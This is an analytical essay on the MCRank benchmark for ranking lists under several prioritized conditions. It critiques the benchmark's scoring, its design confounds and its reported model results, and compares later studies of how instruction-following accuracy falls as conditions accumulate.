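The gold ranking now gets the full score, and each mistake has its own pattern. The two answers with the same tau now differ, because the swap also breaks a pair that belongs to the low-priority condition. *ANCHOR*'s priority check would pass the swap, since Montreal is in front and the check doesn't penalize needless errors on the lower-priority conditions.

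A program can check every pair in a ranking against recorded facts, so scoring doesn't need a language model as a judge. Zhu and colleagues needed one for many of their requirements, and it agreed least with human engineers on questions of order and priority, where Cohen's kappa was 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

When two conditions are mutually exclusive, a simpler method is enough. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing entirely in capitals and writing entirely in lower case, and sorted the responses by whether they followed only the prioritized instruction, only the other one, or neither. A model that often follows the wrong instruction has a problem with priorities, while one that often follows neither, for instance by mixing capitals and lower case, may have a more basic problem.

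Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report the share of answers that meet the high-priority condition. For GPT-4 with short items, it was 39.4% for three items and 35.7% for seven, which they describe as only a slight change. But a random ordering would put a named item at the required end of the list 33.3% of the time with three items and 14.3% with seven, so GPT-4's margin over chance grew from 6.1 to 21.4 percentage points.

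### Whether partial success should count

Exact match can also make a gradual decline look like a collapse, even after a correction for chance. Suppose a model puts each item in its correct place with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its average accuracy is $p$ and its exact match is $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.95 for three items, 0.85 for five and 0.75 for seven, average accuracy falls ten points at each step, while exact match falls from 86% to 44% to 13%. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model breaks down at around five items.

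*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about improvement, in response to reports that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication and addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes when they required every digit to be correct, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by edit distance, roughly the number of wrong digits. Exact accuracy also fell approximately geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. They also reviewed abilities that others had described as sudden on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

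They also showed that a small test set can hide low but real ability. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact accuracy. MCRank has the same limitation, with about 1,000 problems for each combination of list length and number of conditions. A model that was ten times better than chance at ordering seven items would get about two of the 1,000 problems right, and could easily get none.

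The formula is only approximate for rankings because places in a list aren't independent. One misplaced item always displaces at least one other. The formula still explains why Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who cite this argument, found substantial average accuracy in cases where exact match was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues similarly warn that when a list of requirements is longer, a lower result on their strictest score doesn't by itself show that an agent is bad at coordinating them.

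Some sudden changes remain when the score allows partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three text-writing tasks with measures that reward partial overlap with the correct answer, and the jumps remained. It left out two tasks that involve rearranging or repeating words from the prompt, because a wrong answer could still share many words with the correct one. Rankings are an extreme case, since every order of the cities contains the same five names. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition from many random starting points and scored each by its worst error on any single token, a continuous measure. The results still fell into separate clusters. A steep fall in exact match could therefore be an effect of the score or a real breakdown, and researchers need a graded score on the same answers to tell which.

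The choice of score also depends on what the user needs. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* replies to Schaeffer and colleagues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is unhelpful and arbitrary. Partial credit is arbitrary for rankings too, because average accuracy and tau differ on whether it is worse to omit the high-priority condition or to reverse all the priorities. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to hurdling. An athlete's jump height may improve steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they need several steps to go right together. Zhang and colleagues require every active instruction to pass because, with partial credit, a model could score well by following the instructions that don't conflict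 and ignoring the priorities.

Not every user needs the whole order to be correct, however. A teacher who prints a quiz straight from the list may need every question in its place. The recruiter could probably accept Reyes and Tan in the wrong order, but not Okafor at the top. For the recruiter's request, the share of answers that meet the high-priority condition is more informative than exact match or tau.

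## How the MCRank benchmark is built

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built MCRank from items whose properties were already recorded. They attached one to three conditions to each list of items and derived the gold ranking from the recorded properties. This gave them about 16,700 problems without anyone having to rank lists by hand, but the method also involved some choices that make the results harder to interpret.

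### Items with known answers

MCRank has two kinds of items. Short items are a few tokens long, such as the name of a person or place. Paragraphs run to as many as 150 tokens. The conditions come in five types, and each type needs its own kind of fact:

| Type | Example | Source of short items | Source of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | A named item should be last from the left | BIG-bench | Amazon reviews |
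| Locational | Items in Africa at the beginning | T-REx | T-REx, Dice |
| Temporal | Sort by birthday, oldest first | CACD | Dice, SQuAD |
| Trait-based | Sort by size, smallest first | VEC | Amazon reviews, T-REx |
| Reason-based | Items in a given category at the beginning | BIG-bench | DROP |

T-REx matches 11 million simple facts, such as where something is located, with the Wikipedia summaries that contain them. CACD has the birthdates of 2,000 celebrities, and VEC has the sizes and heights of everyday things. The BIG-bench items come from a task of naming the category a list of words belongs to.

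The paragraphs in MCRank come from job advertisements on the website Dice, Amazon reviews, and SQuAD and DROP, two reading tests that pair paragraphs with questions. The job advertisements state a workplace and a deadline, and the reviews mention a size, colour or spice variety. The SQuAD paragraphs have a question about a publication date, and the DROP paragraphs have "how many" questions that require arithmetic.

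MCRank's short items and paragraphs differ in more than length. A list of celebrities contains only names, so the model has to know their birthdays already, whereas a job advertisement states its deadline. The reason-based tasks also differ, since the one with short items is about categories of words and the one with paragraphs involves arithmetic. GPT-4 got 91.5% right on lists of three short items and 28.0% on lists of three paragraphs in these tasks, but the gap may not be due to length alone. To measure the effect of length, a benchmark would have to put the same fact about the same item into both a short line and a long paragraph.

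Positional conditions need no recorded facts. Models had done well in earlier tests on plain requests to put item X in position Y, so Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose harder wording, such as "last from left". They wanted to imitate a user who makes an item look more or less important by moving it to one end. Using the plain wording "X should come last" in half the prompts, with the same items and gold ranking, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the phrasing.

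### From one condition to three

MCRank has 18 scenarios, one for each combination of item kind (short or paragraph), list length (three, five or seven) and number of conditions (one, two or three). Each scenario starts with 200 samples of each type, or 1,000 in all. A sample consists of one condition, a list in random order and a gold ranking.

In the two-condition scenarios, each sample also gets either a sort by character count or an extra positional condition, chosen at random. In the three-condition scenarios, each sample gets both. The character count always has low priority, the original condition medium, and the extra positional condition high. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then recalculated the gold ranking and shuffled the order of the conditions in the prompt.

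Suppose a sample lists Montreal, Nairobi, Rome, Lagos and Berlin, and its original condition is "African cities first". Adding the character-count condition makes the gold ranking Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Montreal. If the high-priority condition then moves Rome to the end, the ranking becomes Lagos, Nairobi, Berlin, Montreal, Rome.

The prompt can state three conditions in six orders. Only one runs from lowest to highest priority, which is the order in which successive stable sorts would apply them. Shuffling the conditions therefore stops a model from succeeding by applying them in the order given. The order may also affect difficulty, but the paper reports no results by order. *MultiConIR*, a benchmark for search queries with several conditions, found that search models were highly sensitive to where the conditions appeared. Giving a model the same MCRank sample in all six orders could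 test for the same sensitivity.

Two filters then removed samples that were unclear because several items had the same character count or because the added conditions left more than one gold ranking. The paragraph scenarios still have 1,000 samples each. The short-item scenarios average 917 samples with one condition, 860 with two and 798 with three.

Some condition types lost more samples than others. Each published score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of samples, so the sample sizes can be worked out by comparing scores. For example, GPT-4's 81.4% on seven short items with a locational condition is 48 correct out of 59. With one condition, all the missing samples are locational, leaving 173 locational samples for three items, 118 for five and 59 for seven. With three conditions and seven short items, only 52 locational and 47 reason-based samples remain, compared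 with 200 each for the temporal and trait-based types.

The overall score pools all the samples, so the types carry different weights at different list lengths. The effect is small in absolute terms, since giving the five types equal weight would raise GPT-4's exact match in that last scenario from 2.3% to 3.7%. But it is easy to avoid by keeping the same number of samples of each type in every scenario.

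### Which answers count as correct

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka say their data and code are in the GitHub repository megagonlabs/MCR. Megagon Labs also has a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but MCRank was not among the five datasets there in late 2025. The paper doesn't explain how the gold ranking orders items when the conditions don't determine their order, which is an important omission.

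The problem arises when a two-condition sample gets the extra positional condition and no character count. If the conditions for the five cities are "African cities first" and "Rome last", Nairobi and Lagos can go in either order, and so can Montreal and Berlin, so four rankings satisfy both conditions. With seven items, one condition of each kind would allow at least 36 rankings.

Such samples should be common. All the positional and locational conditions are partial, and 400 of the 1,000 samples start with one of them. About half of those also get the extra positional condition, so roughly 200 samples have two partial conditions. The filter for non-unique rankings apparently didn't remove them, since the paragraph scenarios are still complete.

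The gold ranking most likely keeps items in their starting order when the conditions don't determine their order, as a stable sort does. For the cities, that gives Nairobi, Lagos, Montreal, Berlin, Rome. This rule is sensible because it moves only what the user asked to move, but it isn't in the prompt. A model that puts Lagos before Nairobi breaks neither condition and still gets an exact match of 0. The benchmark could either include the rule in the prompt or accept every ranking that satisfies the conditions.

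One set of scores also suggests a problem with the samples. On lists of short items with a single locational condition, GPT-4 got 83.2% right with three items, 49.2% with five and 81.4% with seven. ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 show the same dip. List length can't explain it, because the scores recover at seven items. The five-item samples probably differ in some other way, such as their labels or mix of conditions, and are worth checking before plotting accuracy against list length.

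### What the prompt allows

The base prompt contains the conditions, an instruction to sort the items from left to right, and an instruction not to explain the answer. When the items are paragraphs, the model must return only their labels, from "Item-1" onwards, one per line. A paragraph condition about the "last from left" therefore refers to a list that the model writes from top to bottom.

The ban on explanations makes the answers easy to score, but the base scores for GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral therefore measure only what these models can do without writing out their reasoning. The ban affects o1-mini less, because it is a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers.

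Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried a *chain-of-thought*-style prompt, meant to get the model to reason step by step. They told the model to extract the conditions, sort them by priority and apply them one at a time. But they kept the ban on explanations and asked for only the final list, so the model still had nowhere to write down the steps. A better comparison would test each model on the same samples with and without room to write out its reasoning, and score only the last line of the answer.

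### The choice of priorities

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka treat priorities as information the user supplies. The low-priority condition, character count, represents an easy request that matters little to the user. The medium-priority conditions cover the five types. The high-priority condition represents a user who wants a particular item, such as the hardest question or the best candidate, at the top because it matters most or at the bottom because they want to ignore it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka believe that this arrangement, with its random choice of conditions, covers a wide range of what users might ask for.

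The argument is convincing for the high-priority condition, since people do set a single item aside. It is weaker for the character count, which few users would ask for. It also doesn't explain why each kind of condition should always have the same priority. A recruiter might well insist on seeing local candidates first and care less about who comes last. Megagon Labs itself says priorities can differ in hiring.

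Counting characters may also be hard for a language model, because it processes text as tokens, not letters, and a paragraph of 150 tokens has roughly 600 characters. The filter removes exact ties, but a list can still contain paragraphs of 598 and 601 characters, which few people could put in order without counting. When the medium-priority condition is partial, the character count may decide most of the order, so a model can apply every priority correctly and still fail because it miscounts. The paper gives no separate score for sorting by character count. A benchmark could add one, or use a low-priority condition whose values appear in the text, such as a price.

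### Effects that the design mixes together

The fixed priorities make it impossible to tell whether a model has trouble with a priority or with the kind of condition that always has it. The high-priority condition is always positional, and models are bad at positional conditions even when there is nothing to prioritize. These are GPT-4's scores with short items:

| Items | Positional condition alone | High-priority condition met |
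|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.5% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 36.2% |
| 7 | 39.5% | 35.7% |

The comparison is rough because the two columns use different samples, but GPT-4 does only slightly worse when the positional condition competes with others. Most of its failures on the high-priority condition therefore probably have little to do with priority.

The fixed link also makes the priority labels redundant. A model could ignore the words "low", "medium" and "high", always apply the positional condition last, and get the right answer, so success on MCRank doesn't prove that the model used the stated priorities. A test could fix this by rotating the priorities among the three conditions, which can be done in six ways. If the items and conditions stay the same, any change in accuracy must come from the priorities or from the orders they produce.

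Adding conditions also changes the mix of condition types. A fifth of the samples with one condition contain a positional condition, compared with about 60% of those with two conditions and all of those with three. GPT-4 got 38.5% on positional conditions with three short items, but between 72.0% and 91.5% on the other four types. Its average would therefore fall as positional conditions became more common, even if it handled several conditions at once as well as it handled each one alone.

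Another problem is that the paper reports a single score for two different tasks in the two-condition scenarios. One task adds a character count with lower priority than the original condition, and the other adds a positional condition with higher priority. When the original condition is a full sort, adding the character count doesn't change the answer.

A cleaner design would start from a three-condition sample and use the same items to make three versions with one condition, three with two and one with all three. Researchers could then measure how much each condition lowers performance, both alone and in combination. They could also group the results by how many conditions affect the gold ranking and by whether the conditions conflict. In MCRank, conditions conflict only by chance, and the benchmark doesn't report separate scores for samples with and without conflicts.

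### The missing human baseline

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report no human scores. A human baseline would help to separate hard problems from badly worded ones, especially where models scored below chance. When a sample has three conditions and the original one is positional, the sample contains two positional conditions and a character count. With three paragraphs to rank, GPT-4 got 10.5% of these samples right, ChatGPT 9.5%, Llama 3.1 7.0% and Mistral 13.0%. A random order would be right 16.7% of the time.

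Scores below chance suggest that the models' answers often differ systematically from the gold ranking. The models may be making the same mistake, such as overlooking one of the two positional conditions, or the gold ranking may depend on a different interpretation of phrases like "last from right". To find out which, several careful people could rank a hundred of these lists. If they mostly agreed with the gold rankings, the models' answers would be wrong, but if they agreed with one another and not with the gold rankings, the benchmark would need correcting.

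## How accuracy fell on MCRank as items and conditions were added

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran MCRank on five models: o1-mini, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores show what models could do in 2024. The table gives exact-match scores for o1-mini and GPT-4 on short items, with the whole task in one prompt.

| Model and number of conditions | 3 items | 5 items | 7 items |
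|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, one | 81.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| o1-mini, two | 52.6% | 37.1% | 23.2% |
| o1-mini, three | 28.3% | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4, one | 74.4% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4, two | 30.8% | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4, three | 25.1% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

At the easiest point o1-mini ordered about four lists in five correctly, and at the hardest about one in twelve. GPT-4 started only a little lower but ended at about one in forty. The other models also fell steeply, on short items and on paragraphs:

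| Model | Short items, easiest | Short items, hardest | Paragraphs, easiest | Paragraphs, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 81.0% | 8.4% | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.4% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 73.1% | 1.6% | 64.3% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 59.2% | 0.6% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 2.1% | 36.5% | 0.0% |

"Easiest" means three items and one condition, and "hardest" means seven items and three conditions.

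Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a noticeable drop in accuracy from short items to paragraphs, but the difference varied by model and setting. At the easiest point, ChatGPT lost 16.1 points and GPT-4 lost 12.0. Essentially all of GPT-4's loss came from the reason-based conditions, which require arithmetic in the paragraph version. With two conditions and three items, GPT-4 did slightly better on paragraphs (32.1%) than on short items. o1-mini's scores for the two kinds of item were within four points of each other at every list length and number of conditions.

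### Items or conditions

o1-mini's accuracy fell 14.9 points when one-condition tasks went from three items to seven, and 52.7 points when three-item tasks went from one condition to three. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because adding a second condition also makes the scoring stricter and brings in many more positional conditions.

The comparison between two and three conditions is a better guide, since the whole order counts in both cases. It is still imperfect, because all the three-condition lists have the extra positional condition but only about half of the two-condition lists do. The table shows the scores for short items, corrected for chance so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

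| Model and number of conditions | 3 items | 5 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, two | 43.1 | 36.6 | 23.2 |
| o1-mini, three | 14.0 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4, two | 17.0 | 20.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4, three | 10.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

Correcting for lucky guesses removes part of the effect of list length. With three conditions, o1-mini's uncorrected score falls from 28.3% on three items to 14.4% on five, about what you would expect from the loss of lucky guesses, and its corrected score hardly changes. With two conditions, GPT-4's corrected score is higher on five items than on three. Both models do get worse between five items and seven, where luck has almost no effect on the score.

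Adding a third condition removed between 63% and 68% of o1-mini's corrected score at each list length, and between 59% and 65% on paragraphs, so the relative loss was about the same on short lists as on long ones. GPT-4's loss grew with list length, from 40% of its corrected score with three items to 67% with five and 78% with seven. One possible reason is that o1-mini could work through the steps before answering and GPT-4 could not, but these results alone can't confirm that.

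Average accuracy needs the same caution. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka note that it "remains substantial" in the hardest cases, even as exact match approaches zero. Yet with three short items and three conditions, GPT-4's average accuracy was 37.6%, against 33.3% by chance. It did better relative to chance with seven items, placing 27.1% correctly, against 14.3% by chance.

Some scores are below chance. With three paragraphs and three conditions, Mistral ordered 87 of 1,000 lists correctly (8.7%) and ChatGPT got 12.3%. Random shuffling would get about 167 right (16.7%), and these gaps are too large to be bad luck. The models may have made systematic mistakes. They may also have given answers that the scoring program couldn't use, such as ones with a missing label, but the paper doesn't report how many of these there were.

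### Which conditions caused the trouble

The averages hide large differences between types of condition. These are GPT-4's exact-match scores with a single condition:

| Type | Short, 3 items | Short, 5 | Short, 7 | Paragraphs, 3 items | Paragraphs, 5 | Paragraphs, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 38.5% | 44.5% | 39.5% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Locational | 83.2% | 49.2% | 81.4% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
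| Temporal | 72.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| Trait-based | 88.0% | 76.0% | 67.5% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| Reason-based | 91.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 14.5% |

With short items, longer lists lowered GPT-4's accuracy mainly when it had to sort the whole list, by birthday or by size. From three items to seven, its temporal score fell by 25.5 points and its trait-based score by 20.5. On the other three types, where usually only some items have to move, it lost no more than five points, apart from an unusual dip in the locational scores at five items.

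Even the sorting mistakes were mostly small. On lists of seven short items with a trait-based condition, GPT-4's average accuracy was 89.5%, so a typical wrong answer had nearly five items in the right place. A wrong order of seven items can have at most five in the right place. GPT-4 was usually swapping two items, such as two objects of similar size.

In the positional and locational rows, exact match equals average accuracy for all four models with a published breakdown, including GPT-4, apparently because the benchmark scores only the placement that the condition asks for. If it scored every place, the two measures would almost certainly differ. Three of the five wrong orders of three items leave one item in its correct place. GPT-4 got 123 of its 200 three-item positional lists wrong. If those answers had been a random mix of the five wrong orders, about 74 of them would have earned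 a third of a mark each, and GPT-4's average accuracy would have been about 51% instead of 38.5%.

Even then, the two scores would stay equal if a model put the named item at the wrong end, because every other item would move by one place and no item would be in its correct position. But all four models would have had to make that mistake every time, and an equivalent one on the locational conditions.

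### A condition that should have changed nothing

Adding a second condition lowered GPT-4's accuracy on three short items with a trait-based condition from 88.0% to 19.0%, one of the largest drops from adding a second condition. In about half of those two-condition lists, the new condition was a low-priority sort by character count. It probably left the correct order unchanged in nearly all of them, because the trait-based conditions on short items seem to be nearly all full sorts, which leave no ties for character count to break.

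Those lists made up about half of the total, so GPT-4's overall score of 19.0% means that it got at most 38% of them right, down from 88% before the instruction was added. Adding an instruction that didn't change the correct answer therefore lowered its accuracy on these lists by at least 50 points.

This is the best evidence in the MCRank results for Megagon Labs' view that models fail when they have to prioritize conditions. GPT-4 could sort the objects by size when that was the only request. When a less important request was added, GPT-4 apparently either let it affect the order or misunderstood the priority labels.

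Oddly, the score then rose to 31.0% when the lists had all three conditions. With 200 lists of each type, chance would not usually produce a difference of 12 points. Perhaps the labels "low", "medium" and "high" are easier to interpret when all three appear together, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't discuss the rise.

The same part of the results appears to contain a misprint. For Llama 3.1 on three short items with two conditions, exact match is higher than average accuracy for the positional and temporal types, which is impossible. Both exact-match figures are probably ten points too high, because lowering them to 29.4% and 28.0% makes the scores for the individual types consistent with the published overall score of 34.3%.

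With three conditions, most of the differences between condition types disappear. On three short items, GPT-4 scored between 72.0% and 91.5% when each of the four non-positional types was the only condition, but between 28.0% and 31.0% after two more conditions were added. Every list had the same two additions, a character count and a high-priority positional condition, and these evidently affected accuracy more than whether the original condition was about birthdays or places. When the original condition was also positional, GPT-4 scored 9.0%.

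### Why positional conditions went wrong

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the model needs the finished order before it can write the first item. That explanation is plausible for moving the last item of a sorted list to the front. They also apply it to "last from the right", but it doesn't work for a named item. If the only condition is that Rome should be the last from the right, the model can write "Rome" first without working anything out. The scores also don't fit the explanation. The final order of a longer list is harder to work out in advance, but GPT-4 met a single positional condition 38.5% of the time with three short items and 39.5% with seven.

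The similar scores of the two models also give reason to doubt that positional conditions test how well a model can plan ahead. On positional conditions with short items, ChatGPT scored 39.5%, 44.5% and 39.0% at the three list lengths, almost the same as GPT-4. If these conditions tested planning, GPT-4 should have done better, since it is the stronger model. On trait-based conditions with three items, it scored 88.0% and ChatGPT scored 36.5%.

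Ambiguous or self-referring wording would explain both facts, because it would affect the two models in the same way and would not depend on the number of items. Suppose that MCRank's six positional wordings are equally common, and that a model ignores them and returns the list as it was. It would always meet the two that are true of every list. It would meet the two that name an item only when that item was already in the right place, which happens with probability $1/n$. It would never meet the two that move the first item to the end or the last item to the front. Its score for $n$ items would be:

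$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3n}$$

That gives 44.4% for three items, 40.0% for five and 38.1% for seven. GPT-4 scored 38.5%, 44.5% and 39.5%. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give the actual mix of wordings, but it means GPT-4's scores are no evidence that it could follow these conditions at all.

Scoring each wording separately would do much to show why models fail. If they fail on "last from right" but succeed on "last from left", the problem is either interpreting the phrase or putting an item first. Adding the plain request "put Rome first" would show which.

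### How often models met the high-priority condition

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report how often three of the models met the high-priority condition, which is always positional:

| Model | Short, 3 items | Short, 5 | Short, 7 | Paragraphs, 3 items | Paragraphs, 5 | Paragraphs, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 34.0% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4 | 39.4% | 36.2% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% |
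| Llama 3.1 | 37.0% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 35.7% |

The most surprising row is o1-mini's. It had the best exact-match scores on short items but met the high-priority condition less often than the other two models, even though it was the only one that could reason before answering. This counts against the idea that models fail mainly because they have to write the first item before knowing the final order, since a model that reasons first should have the least trouble with that.

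Pezeshkpour and Hruschka understate the importance of the high-priority condition when they conclude that it is "only partially responsible" for the low scores. They reason that models met it much more often than they got the whole order right. But an answer can't be fully correct unless it meets this condition, so the rate at which models met it is an upper limit on exact match. If the reported rates are for lists with three conditions, which the paper doesn't specify, o1-mini could have got at most 34.0% of the three-item lists right, and it got 28.3%. Nearly all its failures there included a failure on the high-priority condition. With seven items, the limit was 31.0% and the score 8.4%, so errors in the rest of the order had become a serious problem too.

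GPT-4 met the high-priority positional condition about as often as it met a positional condition on its own, so it probably struggled with the wording rather than the priority. This inference is weaker for Llama 3.1. On seven short items, it met a positional condition 46.0% of the time when that was the only condition, but met the high-priority one only 33.4% of the time, so the other conditions seem to have interfered.

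### A later run with multiple-choice answers

No one seems to have published a run of the original task on models from 2025 or 2026, but one later study used MCRank questions in a different format. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, including Hruschka, 2025) examined whether models can learn from their mistakes without retraining. Each question had five items and three conditions, and the model chose the correct order from four options. Each model answered 250 practice questions, was shown the right answers, wrote a critique of each attempt and condensed the critiques into a page of advice. The researchers then tested the model on 250 new questions, with and without that advice in the prompt.

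| Model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking version | 46.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3, instruct version | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 32.8% |

Only the first three are reasoning models. Guessing would score 25%, so these figures are not comparable with the exact-match scores from 2024, where guessing the order of five items would score below 1%.

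The options also make some questions much easier. In one question that Hassell and colleagues print, a bookshelf has to come last, and only one of the four options puts it there, so a model could answer correctly while ignoring the other two conditions. If the wrong options are random orders, a model that applied only a condition of this kind and guessed among any remaining options would score about 74%. GPT-5's 81.6% is therefore modest evidence that it could combine three conditions. Its 98.0% with advice is much better evidence, because a model could hardly score that high without using the other conditions too.

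The task was still hard for these models. GPT-5 used about 2,400 tokens per practice question, nearly six times as many as on questions about which medical paper an article cites. Each model had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Without advice, Qwen3-VL reached that limit on 25.1% of the test questions, and these counted as wrong. It answered about 62% of the rest correctly.

The advice suggests that the wording of some conditions may have been unclear to the models. Qwen3-VL's version begins by explaining that "last from right" means the leftmost position and "last from left" the rightmost, which would hardly need to come first if the phrases were obvious. The advice also covered other points, so clearer wording can't account for all of its benefit. It helped only the reasoning models, which suggests that understanding the conditions is not enough if a model can't work through them before answering.

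The printed questions contain a second ambiguity, in how they state priorities. One condition reads "Sort the items with a medium priority based on their height". It is intended to give sorting by height medium priority, but it could just as well mean that only items with medium priority should be sorted by height. Qwen3-VL's responses followed the second meaning. In one critique, it labeled the ant, the shoe and the sofa low-priority and the apartment medium-priority, although the question assigns them no priorities. It then recommended dividing the items into priority groups before sorting.

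GPT-4 may have read the labels the same way in 2024. A prompt with one condition doesn't need a priority label, so any misreading would have started when a second condition was added, which is also when GPT-4's trait-based score collapsed. Rerunning the same lists with the wording "Sort all the items by height (this condition has medium priority)" would show how much of the collapse the labels caused.

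## Why success falls as conditions accumulate

Clearer wording might win back some of the accuracy that GPT-4 lost on MCRank. But more conditions also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model meets condition $i$ with probability $p_i$, and failing one condition makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. Its chance of meeting all $k$ conditions is then the product of the separate chances:

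$$P(\text{all } k) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

A model that meets each of ten conditions 95% of the time would meet all ten about 60% of the time. To meet all ten 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99% of the time.

The rival explanation is that conditions interfere with one another. Adding a condition might make the others harder to meet, which would lower the numbers in the formula. Failures might also often occur together, in which case the formula would be wrong. To test this, researchers need the *per-condition rate*, the share of single conditions that a model meets, and the *all-conditions rate*, the share of answers that meet every condition. Two recent studies measured both, but their conditions concerned the form of a text, such as its word count, rather than the order of a list.

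### Each condition also gets harder

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built ManyIFEval, a benchmark based on IFEval. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction, dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely followed even alone. They then gave ten models the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. A program checked every instruction. The program passed 21.3% of answers with ten instructions, but GPT-4o passed 65.7% when it did the checking instead.

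The table compares the all-conditions rate at ten instructions with two predictions. The first is the model's success rate on a single instruction, raised to the tenth power. The second is its per-condition rate when given ten instructions, also raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Rate alone | Rate among ten | Predicted from rate alone | Predicted from rate among ten | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
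| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B were equally reliable with one instruction, but with ten, Claude followed them all 48% of the time and Qwen 2%. Multiplying their single-instruction success rates can't explain this gap, since it would predict the same result for both. Qwen's success rate on each instruction fell by 20 percentage points as instructions accumulated, while Claude's fell by only two.

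The formula's predictions are close when it uses the lower rates. Harada and colleagues did a more precise version of this calculation for six models, giving each kind of instruction its own success rate. Their predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used rates measured with each instruction given alone, and by 2 points when they used rates measured with ten given together. Both explanations are therefore partly right for these instructions, because adding instructions lowers the success rate on each one and the lower rates multiply.

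Studies that mention only multiplication may therefore leave out part of the explanation. *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding benchmark, uses multiplication to explain why most leading models score below 50% with three or more instructions. But by multiplication alone, a model that followed a single instruction 85% of the time should still follow all three 61% of the time.

StyleMBPP, Harada and colleagues' second benchmark, applies up to six style rules to 500 Python programming problems, and its results show interference between rules. When the only rule was to keep every line within 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. When all six rules applied, they followed it 20% and 2% of the time. The cause may be the rule that requires the MIT License notice. One line of the standard notice has 78 characters, and the "# " that marks it as a Python comment brings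 it to 80, so a model that copied the line this way would exceed the limit. The six rules are still compatible, since GPT-4o met all of them in 68% of its answers.

Harada and colleagues also tried to predict performance at instruction counts they had not tested. They used logistic regression, with the number of instructions $n$ as the only input:

$$\ln\frac{P(n)}{1-P(n)} = a + bn$$

Here $P(n)$ is the all-conditions rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model's results. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions predicted the rate for ten with an average error of 3 points. The error was 9 points with data up to seven instructions and 15 with data up to five. About 500 answers were enough for a stable fit when the test covered the same range of counts. The method is useful for predicting one or two instructions ahead, but it does not replace testing a model at the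 number a user needs.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a larger test, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt contains one to twelve conditions, drawn from 36 types. A prompt with four conditions might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes certain words. Vasileva used fixed rules to check whether each answer met each condition, making 369,753 checks across 15 models from eight families. The rates below exclude the roughly 15% of checks that were on deliberately impossible prompts.

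The average per-condition rate fell gradually and closely followed this formula:

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added condition therefore reduced the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight conditions, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The rate of meeting all conditions fell much faster than the rate of meeting individual ones. It was 70.7% with one condition, 5.7% with eight, and 1.4% with twelve. With eight conditions, models still met about 41% of the individual conditions. GPT-5.5 did best, but its all-conditions rate dropped below 50% at seven conditions. Twelve of the 15 models were below 50% at three conditions or fewer.

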